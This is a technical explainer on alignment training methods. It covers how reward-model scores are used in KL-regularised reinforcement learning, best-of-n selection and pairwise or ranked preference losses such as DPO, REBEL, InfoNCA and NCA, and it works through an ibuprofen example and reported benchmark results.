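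How to treat a 60–40 split depends on the annotators' role. If they are extending the designers' judgement, the split is mostly noise, and the designers can overrule everyone. If they are giving evidence about a fact, such as whether a medical claim is true, the developer should pick annotators for their expertise and can reasonably take the majority's answer. If the question is what the community thinks, the split itself is the answer, and a majority verdict would discard it. If the annotators have authority, majority rule is a natural starting point, but fairness may call for giving a minority extra weight.

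The jobs also need different quality checks. Coyne places InstructGPT in the first category, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. That is a sensible way to choose assistants but not representatives. Agreement between annotators indicates quality when there is a right answer, but a representative panel ought to disagree about as much as the public does.

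Coyne thinks that a single person paid to compare chatbot answers has no authority, and that a group of them can acquire it only if they are a random or representative sample and the company agrees to be bound by their judgments. Sana and colleagues' lottery addresses the first condition. No training method can meet the second, since it depends on what the company does when it dislikes the result.

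Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question. For instance, doctors could judge medical accuracy, while a representative panel decides how much offensive language is acceptable. If a company advertises such a panel and then removes the members who disagree with the company, it is still making the decisions, and Coyne argues that it keeps most of the responsibility for any resulting harm.

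## How does the score serve as a reward in reinforcement learning?

When developers use the score as a reward, they train the policy to balance a high average score against the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

### The objective and its solution

For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is an output sampled from π, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At β = 1, a change to the policy that adds one unit of KL divergence is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by at least one point.

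The best policy has an exact formula:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each output's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score. Dividing each product by Z(x), the sum of the products over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this policy is best, rearrange the formula to give the score: r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x). Putting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

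J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well. (DPO starts from the same rearranged formula.)

Suppose that someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with aspirin, and that the model has only three possible answers. With β = 1, the calculation runs as follows:

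| | Vague answer | Careful answer | Dismissive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Score | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reference probability × e^score | 1.36 | 2.22 | 0.20 |
| New probability | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The average score rises from 1.10 to 1.53 at a KL divergence of 0.21, so the objective is 1.33. Leaving the policy unchanged would give an objective of 1.10. Always writing the careful answer would raise the average score to 2, but it would also raise the KL divergence to 1.20, so the objective would be only 0.80.

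A smaller β makes divergence cheaper, and the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest score:

| β | Vague | Careful | Dismissive | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.0002 | 1.97 | 1.05 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

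The formula multiplies the odds of one output over another by exp(score gap/β). Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the gaps, so it doesn't change the odds. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

The formula also shows how the penalty protects against errors in the score. At β = 1, an output that the reference policy produces once in a million times needs a score 13.8 points higher to become as likely as one that the reference policy produces almost always. At β = 0.1, it needs a score only 1.4 points higher, and an error in the score could easily be that large.

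### How training approaches the solution

No one can calculate π\* for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 outputs of 100 tokens. Developers instead approach π\* by repeatedly generating a batch of outputs with the current policy, scoring them and updating the policy.

The update relies on a result called the policy gradient. For each sampled output, the training algorithm computes the change in the weights that would raise the log of the output's probability fastest, then multiplies that change by the output's score. The average of these products points in the direction that raises the expected score fastest. The method needs only the value of the score, so the reward can come from a neural network, a judge that writes out a verdict, or a program that runs tests.

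Raw scores make this estimate noisy. If every score lies between 100 and 102, each update strongly raises the probability of the sampled output, and the small differences that matter emerge only after averaging over many samples. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, such as the score they expect for that prompt, and call the difference the output's advantage. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it can greatly reduce the noise.

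Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second network called a critic, which learns to predict the final score from an unfinished output. PPO also makes several updates from each batch, but the policy changes after the first. To correct for this, PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the output. It then limits the ratio's effect, typically to a 20 percent change. Once a token in a good output has become 1.2 times as likely, raising its probability further no longer improves the training objective for that batch.

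Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic, which saves the memory and computation of a second large network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, give the advantage of output i as

a_i = (r_i − average score in the group) / (standard deviation in the group).

If a group contains one of each answer to the ibuprofen question, the vague answer scores 1, the careful one 2 and the dismissive one 0, for an average of 1. Subtracting the average gives advantages of 0, +1 and −1, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.82 scales them to 0, +1.22 and −1.22. The vague answer's advantage of 0 does not directly raise or lower its probability, but the answer still becomes less likely as the careful one becomes more likely.

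Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. Scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 0.99 produce the same advantages as 1, 2 and 0, so a difference that is probably noise moves the policy as much as a real one. The division also changes how strongly a given β holds the policy back. Under the reference policy in the example, scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. With very large groups and β = 1, the first round therefore moves the policy toward the distribution that the exact formula gives for β = 0.7. Once the policy reaches that distribution, the standard deviation is only 0.52, so the same β holds the policy back less.

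If all the outputs in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This often happens with pass/fail rewards. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, drops prompts that the policy already solves every time and, in most stages, those it never solves.

### One score for a whole output

The scoring function usually rates an output only when it is complete. Suppose a 300-word answer about ibuprofen contains an excellent warning and one false statement about dosage, and scores above its group's average. GRPO gives every token in the answer the same positive advantage, so the update makes the false statement more likely along with the warning. Training can separate the two only by averaging over many outputs, including some that contain the warning without the false statement. The problem grows with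 length. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, an output in the reinforcement learning stage can run to 128,000 tokens.

PPO's critic can help because its predicted score changes over the course of the answer. If the prediction drops just after the false statement, the tokens there get a lower advantage. But the critic learns to make these predictions from the same final scores, so they can be poor for individual tokens.

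Distillation provides a much denser signal. In the last main stage of training Nemotron 3.5 Super, a student model writes an answer, and a specialist teacher model assigns a probability to each token. The token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.01 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is −3.0. The advantages show exactly where the student differs from the teacher, but this method requires a good teacher, and training one for open-ended writing usually means using a score for the whole output.

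### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to use a score, called best-of-n, requires no training. The reference policy writes n outputs, the scoring function rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This takes n times as much computation for every answer, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its extra computation once, during training.

Selecting the best output also moves the output distribution away from the reference policy. The divergence is at most

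ln n − (n − 1)/n,

a bound that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends to other measures of distance. For n = 16 it comes to 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8.

The formula can be derived by assigning each possible output a number u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below it. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The highest-scoring of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), so values near 1 become up to n times as common. The average logarithm of that density is ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u is −1/n.

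This argument assumes that each output has a negligible probability. If some do not, the true divergence is smaller. In the ibuprofen example, best-of-16 returns the careful answer 99.7 percent of the time, and the divergence is 1.18 instead of 1.84. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) therefore proposes estimating the divergence from the reference probabilities of the outputs actually selected.

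Best-of-n can't move very far because the bound grows only with the logarithm of n. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used up to 191 samples in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, which limits the divergence to about 4.3. Their policies trained by reinforcement learning reached about 14. Matching that by selection would take more than three million samples per answer. Reinforcement learning is more powerful because it can move further, but this also takes the policy further into regions where the score may be wrong.

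### Reshaping the score

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the scale makes no difference if the order stays the same. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Gaps between Bradley–Terry scores don't measure how much better one output is than another, so developers often transform the score before using it as a reward.

One approach subtracts a baseline for each prompt from the score. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have the starting model write up to five answers to each prompt before reinforcement learning begins. They score these answers and subtract their mean score from the score of every new answer to the same prompt. An answer that scores 3 earns a reward of 2 on a prompt where the starting model averaged 1, but only 0.5 on a prompt where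 it averaged 2.5. They call the results contrastive rewards, although the method is ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and does not involve contrastive training on pairs.

The researchers tested this on Llama 7B, using 100 prompts for each task. GPT-4 compared the answers, and people decided the cases where it called a tie or changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Wins over ordinary PPO exceeded losses by 17.7 percentage points on harmlessness and 28 points on summaries. On helpfulness, the margin is 23.0 points in one of the paper's tables and 18.5 in another. In a separate test with Mistral 7B, attacks designed to elicit dangerous answers succeeded 4.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent after ordinary PPO. The two models scored almost the same on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, at 6.90 and 6.88.

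It isn't obvious why the baseline helps so much. Subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change the exact solution, and PPO's critic already provides a baseline. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting a baseline by itself and found no improvement. A better baseline can still make the updates less noisy, which may matter more when the critic is poor. But Shen and colleagues also changed how PPO rescales rewards during training, so part of the gain may come from a different balance between the score and the KL penalty.

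Wang and colleagues go further and change the shape of the score. They choose a reference answer for each prompt that is good enough, with score r_ref(x), and use the reward

u(x, y) = ln σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the chance that a person prefers the output to the reference answer. The new reward is the logarithm of this chance. With β = 1, the exact solution multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by this chance. One would get the same distribution by sampling from the reference policy, having a person compare each output with the reference answer, and keeping only the outputs that the person prefers.

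The transformation mainly affects outputs that are already good. Suppose one answer beats the reference answer 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the second answer by 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies them by only 1.01. Far below the reference answer, the transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw score, so training still strongly favours better answers over bad ones. In the ibuprofen example, with the vague answer as the reference, the new probabilities are 0.48 for vague, 0.42 for careful and 0.10 for dismissive. The policy changes less than with raw scores, so a developer would need a smaller β to change it as much.

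The logarithm also provides a natural way to combine several scores, which is to add them. Adding logarithms multiplies the chances, so the sum of two transformed scores is the logarithm of the chance that the output is good in both respects, provided that people judge the two independently. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that does so 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. The raw scores have the same total for both answers, so training on them would favour neither. The transformed scores favour the balanced answer, which has a 0.81 chance of being good in both respects, compared with 0.45 for the other. The sum therefore behaves like a logical "and", because a very high score on one property can't make up for failing on another. The same rule could combine scores from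 different stakeholder groups. Their separate scores lack a common zero, but the reference answer would provide one.

To test the method, the researchers fitted two small scoring functions to Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness and trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO. They used a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, an estimate of the score that 85 percent of the starting model's answers fall below. The transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw score at every level of KL divergence, whether the judge was a larger scoring function or a larger PaLM 2 model. It also led to fewer answers with very low or suspiciously high scores.

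When the researchers combined the two properties, the sum of transformed scores also beat the best weighted average of raw scores. This held in best-of-n selection and at low KL divergence, where the policy has had little chance to exploit errors, so the "and" effect itself seems to help. The choice of reference answer matters, though. Applying the log-sigmoid function without one, which amounts to using a reference score of zero for every prompt, gave worse results than the raw score. The larger scoring function had learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could have missed errors that they shared, but the PaLM 2 judge agreed with it, which makes this less of a worry.

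### Where laboratories still use learned scores

Developers now avoid learned scores where a program can check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives two reasons. A program returns the same verdict every time and uses almost no compute, and a policy can more easily find flaws in a learned approximation. The developers of Mellum 2 used no learned rewards. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in their reinforcement learning data had an answer that a program could check, so noise from a reward model could never dominate the updates.

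Even when answers can be checked for correctness, a developer might want to reward other qualities. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and length as further considerations in mathematics and coding.

Laboratories still use learned rewards for requests that no program can check. In Amazon's recipe, Chang and colleagues first train an open model with 106 billion parameters on example answers, then run seven stages of reinforcement learning, ordered from the reward that is hardest to game to the one that is easiest. Mathematics and coding come first, and a reward based on preferences comes last. This order limits how long the model trains on the weakest reward, but it doesn't protect earlier gains, since every stage updates the same weights. A rubric judge for following instructions comes early because the model already does much of what the judge rewards and so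 has little room to game it.

The last stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1 to 89.1 percent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on creative writing. Scores on two of the three search benchmarks changed little, while the third fell from 54.0 to 51.4. On creative writing, Chang and colleagues' model still scores below GLM-4.5-Air, the official model built from the same base, which reaches 60.3 percent.

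NVIDIA trains Nemotron 3.5 Super with both kinds of reward in a single stage, sending each output either to a program that checks it or to a reward model. A solution to a programming competition problem, for example, gets a reward of 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an earlier and larger NVIDIA model, describes a similarly broad stage that applied GRPO to mathematics, code, safety and chat, with 16 outputs per prompt.

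For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the researchers also trained a separate alignment teacher for chat, mainly on learned preferences. The teacher's reward model writes out its reasoning and compares every answer to a prompt with the same answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B. The reward is the average of the scores on separate criteria. The final model then learns by distillation from this teacher and from teachers for reasoning, coding and vision, so the learned score influences the final model partly through the chat teacher.

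The results for chat depend on who judges. On NVIDIA's own benchmark, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7 percent of comparisons and Nemotron 3 Ultra won 34.3 percent. In the public Text Arena, where people vote, their early ratings were about equal, at 1420 and 1426 after adjusting for style. Matching the older model is an achievement for Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has less than a quarter as many parameters, but the human votes didn't show the large improvement that Gemini's judgments did. The models also differ in much more than the alignment teacher, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the learned score.

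*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek has replaced the scalar head with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The policy serves as that reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning when it judges. However, a model that grades its own writing may miss the same flaws when judging as when writing, and a separate scoring function would have some chance of catching them.

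## How does the score serve in training on pairs of outputs?

Training on pairs uses the score only to prepare the data. For each prompt, developers sample several outputs, usually from the model they are about to train, and score them all. They mark the highest-scoring output as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Training then raises the log-probability of the chosen output relative to that of the rejected one. In the simplest version, developers don't sample or score any new outputs during training.

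Developers choose the pairs in different ways. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs the best output with a random one from the same set. In one experiment, *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) pairs the best of five outputs with the worst.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective, rearranged to give the score:

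r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

The term with Z(x) is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. As Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, set out, one can therefore put the policy being trained in place of π\* and fit it to preference pairs directly, as if it were a scoring function. With s(y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the loss on a pair is

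−ln σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)).

The quantity s(y) is the policy's implicit reward. It is zero for every output before training, and it rises when the policy makes an output more likely than the reference policy did.

In the ibuprofen example from the previous section, with β = 1, the exact solution has these implicit rewards:

| | Vague answer | Careful answer | Dismissive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
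| Score | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability at the exact solution | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Implicit reward | −0.33 | 0.67 | −1.33 |

Each answer's implicit reward is 1.33 below its score, because ln Z(x) is 1.33. The implicit rewards of the careful and dismissive answers differ by 2, as their scores do.

DPO finds this solution if people label the pairs and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They would choose the careful answer over the dismissive one 88 percent of the time, and the average loss over their choices is lowest at a gap of 2. But a scoring function picks the careful answer every time. The loss is then 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. Plain DPO therefore uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair with scores of 2 and 1.99 gets the same label and the same loss at any given gap.

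In practice the gap stays finite, because training stops and because the push weakens as the gap grows. At a gap of 4, the push is about a twenty-eighth of what it was at the start. A variant called identity preference optimization (IPO) instead sets a target of 1/(2β) for the gap in log-ratios and penalises the squared distance from it. This keeps the gap from growing without limit, but every pair has the same target, whatever its scores.

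### Keeping the size of the gap

Other methods take the target from the scores. Write d for the difference in implicit rewards between the chosen and rejected outputs, and Δ for the difference in their scores. Reward distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024, minimises

(d − Δ)².

For the careful and dismissive answers, the loss is zero at d = 2, so if d has reached 4, training reduces it toward 2. For the pair with scores of 2 and 1.99, the target is 0.01, so the policy hardly changes.

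Reward-aware preference optimization, which NVIDIA first used to train a model in 2024, is a family of losses that includes this one. It multiplies the scores by a factor that the developer chooses, and it allows different measures of the distance between d and Δ. NVIDIA's original version compares probabilities rather than gaps. With the factor set to 1, and leaving out a constant, its loss is

−σ(Δ) ln σ(d) − σ(−Δ) ln σ(−d).

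This is the DPO loss averaged over labels that favour the chosen output with probability σ(Δ). Like the squared loss, it is lowest at d = Δ, but it depends little on the exact size of large gaps. If the target is 6 and the gap is 4, the squared loss still has a large gradient, while this loss has a very small one because the two probabilities, 0.998 and 0.982, are nearly equal.

Sun and colleagues compared these losses using a 340-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judges. It scored the outputs that went into the training pairs, and it judged the trained models against the models they started from. The win rates on held-out prompts were:

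| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Reward-aware, probability version | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Reward-aware, squared version | 63.3% | 72.1% |

Using the size of the score gap between two outputs did not improve results here, and the squared loss did clearly worse. Large score gaps may be noisy, which would most harm a loss that is meant to match them. The results for the larger model come from a single run of each method.

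REBEL uses the same squared loss but repeats the process in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy becomes the reference policy and generates two new outputs for each prompt. Training then fits the differences in implicit reward to the differences in score. If the fit were perfect, each round would multiply the odds between outputs by the same factor. On the ibuprofen question, two rounds with β = 1 would give the same policy as one round with β = 0.5, which generates the careful answer 81 percent of the time. Because the reference policy changes each round, the loss doesn't keep the policy close to the original model in later rounds unless the developer adds a separate penalty to the score.

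Gao and colleagues prove that the method can compete with any policy whose outputs the sampled data cover, if the fit is good on average over those data. The fit doesn't have to be good for every possible output.

Comparing REBEL with DPO isolates the effect of the loss, because both were run in the same rounds and DPO's labels came from the same score. Each method trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. At 1.4 billion parameters, REBEL won 55.1 percent of these comparisons and DPO won 47.2 percent. At 2.8 billion, the figures were 70.2 and 63.1 percent. REBEL's policies had moved slightly further from the starting model, which might account for a little of the difference.

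REBEL's advantage over DPO was smaller when both were used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of five outputs. After one round, REBEL had a length-corrected win rate of 48.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, compared with 44.9 percent for DPO and 22.9 percent for the starting model. On Arena-Hard, REBEL scored 34.5 and DPO 34.0. Two more rounds of REBEL hardly changed the AlpacaEval result, but the Arena-Hard score fell to 30.0, which Gao and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

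How the pairs were drawn could explain the difference. Two random summaries from one policy often have nearly equal scores, and DPO then gives the pair full weight even though its label may be noise. The best and worst of five summaries usually have scores that are far apart, so their order captures most of the information in the scores.

### More than two outputs

A developer who has scored four outputs and keeps two throws half the scores away. Chen, He and colleagues, in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, extend DPO to any number of outputs with a method called InfoNCA. It converts the scores into target shares that add up to 1:

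p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α).

The same formula without α turns the policy's implicit rewards into a second set of shares, q_i. The loss is −Σ p_i ln q_i, which is lowest when the two sets match. With α = 1, the target shares in the ibuprofen example are 0.24 for the vague answer, 0.67 for the careful one and 0.09 for the dismissive one. The policy's shares all start at 0.33, so training raises the careful answer's share and lowers the other two, with the largest drop for the dismissive answer. As α approaches zero, the best output's target share approaches 1, and with two outputs the loss becomes that of DPO.

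Chen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts. Each prompt has four answers from various language models, rated from 0 to 10 by GPT-4. The researchers compared InfoNCA with several ways of making pairs from the same ratings:

| | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval | Human preference over standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
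| Standard DPO: best answer against a random other | 7.34 | 90.6% | – |
| DPO: best answer against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO: all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |

InfoNCA did best on the two automatic tests, but people liked the model trained on the best answer paired with each of the others at least as much. The case for using all four answers is therefore stronger than the case for a special loss.

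Results are mixed on whether extra answers help. Chen and colleagues found that going from two answers per prompt to four raised InfoNCA's MT-Bench score from 7.38 to 7.63. For several answers, the probability version of reward-aware preference optimization is the same loss as InfoNCA, apart from a constant. Yet when Sun and colleagues went from two answers to four, the win rate rose by 1.1 points for the 8B model and fell by 1.6 for the 70B model. They had sampled every answer from one model. UltraFeedback's answers come from models of very different quality, so its extra answers probably carry more information.

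*SWEPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the outputs into those that score above the mean and those that score below it. If four outputs score 8, 7, 3 and 2, the mean is 5, so the first two form the positive group and the other two the negative group. Each output's weight grows exponentially with its distance from the mean, so the policy learns most from the outputs that score 8 and 2. The loss is minus the logarithm of the positive group's share of the weighted total.

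Sampling too few outputs can cause errors, for instance in the length of the policy's answers. This error has a proven upper bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of outputs sampled, so sampling four times as many would halve the bound. The proof assumes that the positive outputs are a fair sample of acceptable ones, so the bound does not apply if the score itself favours length.

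Gupta and colleagues also object that InfoNCA can make a poor output more likely. It can do so only when training has made that output less likely than its score warrants. If training had pushed the dismissive answer's share down to 0.05, InfoNCA would raise it back towards its target of 0.09, because a share of 0.05 would exaggerate the difference in scores. SWEPO has no such target and would keep pushing the answer down.

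Other methods train on the complete ranking but ignore how far apart the scores are. They usually use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. In the example, people would pick the careful answer from all three with probability 0.67, and then the vague answer over the dismissive one with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has probability 0.49. DPO extends to rankings by using its implicit rewards in place of the scores.

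*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) proposes another family of losses, f-RPO, which gives each rank a weight. In the version that did best on most models, the loss is a weighted sum of σ(s(y)) over the outputs. For three outputs, training raises s(y) for the top one with weight 0.67 and for the middle one with weight 0.11, and lowers it for the bottom one with weight 0.78.

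Haldar and colleagues ranked five answers per prompt with a reward model and kept only rankings in which neighbouring scores were well separated. On AlpacaEval, their method beat the untrained Llama 3B in 94.8 percent of comparisons and the untrained Llama 8B in 55.3 percent. The Plackett–Luce version of DPO did so in 68.9 and 48.6 percent. Most of this gain came from the new loss, not from using rankings. To measure what rankings alone add, they checked how well the trained model's log-probabilities reproduced the reward model's ranking. On the smallest model, going from pairs to rankings raised the correlation only from 0.100 to 0.113, while the best f-RPO loss raised it to 0.165.

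### When the chosen output becomes less likely

DPO depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so it can succeed on a pair while making both outputs less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Suppose training on the ibuprofen question uses only the pair of careful and dismissive answers. These two policies have the same gap of 2, and so the same DPO loss:

| | Vague | Careful | Dismissive | Average score |
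|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Exact solution | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.53 |
| Displaced policy | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 1.14 |

The displaced policy writes the chosen answer half as often as before. The probability has moved to the vague answer, which wasn't in the pair. Adding a second pair that includes the vague answer would rule this out in this example, but a real model has far more possible outputs than any dataset can cover, and some of the outputs left out may be much worse than vague.

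A DPO step can lower the chosen output's log-probability when both outputs depend on the same weights and the rejected output is more sensitive to them. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen output's log-probability with respect to the weights, and g_r the same for the rejected output. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction g_c − g_r. Suppose a model has two weights, g_c is (1, 0) and g_r is (2, 1). The step then goes in the direction (−1, −1), which lowers the chosen output's log-probability by 1 unit and the rejected output's by 3. The gap between them still widens by 2, as intended.

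In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama models on UltraFeedback with DPO and compared the implicit rewards before and after each step. The chosen output's reward sometimes fell, and the rejected output's sometimes rose. The models that had not yet learned to follow instructions behaved somewhat more as expected, though not reliably.

Suppose DPO has settled at a minimum of its loss, the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and someone adds one more comparison with a tiny weight. Bareilles and colleagues also prove that, after retraining to the nearby minimum, the gap in implicit reward between the two outputs in that comparison can't be smaller than before. There is no such guarantee for the chosen output's own implicit reward. They find a condition that would be sufficient for one, but it concerns a matrix with a row for every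 possible output, and they consider it highly unlikely that a language model would meet it. A model that stored a separate score for each output would always raise the preferred output's score, so the problem comes from the generalisation that makes language models useful.

One repair is to fix the level of each implicit reward as well as the gaps. Chen and colleagues' second method, NCA, uses the same target shares p_i as InfoNCA, but its loss for K outputs is

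−Σ [p_i ln σ(s_i) + (1/K) ln σ(−s_i)].

The first term raises an output's implicit reward and the second lowers it. The two terms balance at s_i = ln(K·p_i). In the ibuprofen example, this gives −0.31 for the vague answer, 0.69 for the careful one and −1.31 for the dismissive one, very close to the exact solution. Subtracting 5 from all three would leave the InfoNCA loss unchanged but make the NCA loss much higher.

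Chen and colleagues compared DPO and NCA on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, where the chosen output is often the correct answer. DPO made the chosen outputs less likely, while NCA made them more likely. The larger of their two models, Mixtral 8×7B, averaged 56.3 percent on eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics before this training. DPO lowered the average to 50.1 percent, and NCA raised it to 57.9 percent. With the smaller Mistral model, DPO raised the average from 24.5 to 25.5 percent, and NCA raised it to 35.7 percent.

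Displacement is a plausible reason for DPO's poor results, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because NCA differs in other ways. NCA also stops raising the chosen output's likelihood once it reaches its target, and it performed better than DPO when the policy moved far from the starting model. When trained on the general instructions in UltraFeedback, NCA scored 7.52 on MT-Bench and did no better than DPO on AlpacaEval, although people preferred its answers 59.4 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for reasoning and suggest that DPO may suit general instructions, where answers aren't simply right or wrong.

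A chosen output should not always become more likely, however. Suppose a dataset's chosen answer deserves 8 out of 10 and its rejected answer 6, but the model already writes answers that deserve 9. Making the chosen answer more likely would then make the model worse. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, therefore offer two losses, written here with s_c and s_r for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected outputs:

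- APO-zero: −σ(s_c) + σ(s_r)
- APO-down: σ(s_c) − σ(s_c − s_r)

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits data better than the model's own writing. For two outputs, APO-zero is the same as the best version of f-RPO, apart from a factor of two. APO-down lowers the probability of both outputs, the rejected one more, which suits data worse than the model's own writing. In the APO experiments, DPO first behaved like APO-zero and later like APO-down, regardless of the data.

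### Choosing which pairs to train on

A developer with many scored outputs can choose which pairs to train on. A large difference in score seems desirable because the label is then more likely to be right. A small difference in implicit reward also seems desirable because the model hasn't yet learned to tell the outputs apart. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that these two rules often conflict. If a pair differs greatly in both score and implicit reward, the label is clear but the model has little left to learn from it.

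They combine the rules in a measure called alignment potential:

|difference in score| − |difference in implicit reward|.

The two differences are equal at the exact solution, so the measure estimates how far the model is from it. DPO's implicit reward is zero for every output before training, so Huang and colleagues replace it with the average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant.

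The absolute values protect against mistakes by the reward model. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the measure would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average for the dataset, and the pair would look extremely valuable. With them, it is 0.7, which is below the average of 1.3. However, the measure treats a confidently wrong model like a confidently right one, so it also passes over pairs in which the model badly needs correcting.

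The researchers tested the measure by using it to select 40 percent of a public dataset, about 24,000 pairs, and training two models on them with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. The selected pairs raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B, compared with a random 40 percent. Arena-Hard results rose by 4.7 and 7.1 points. The selected pairs also did better than those chosen by either rule alone.

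The benefit was less consistent when Huang and colleagues had the models generate new prompts and used the measure to choose 10,000 pairs from the results. With SimPO, adding these pairs to Llama's training data raised its AlpacaEval result to 43.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent after adding 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. With DPO, the two results were almost equal, at 42.8 and 42.7 percent. The constant that balances the two differences also needs tuning.

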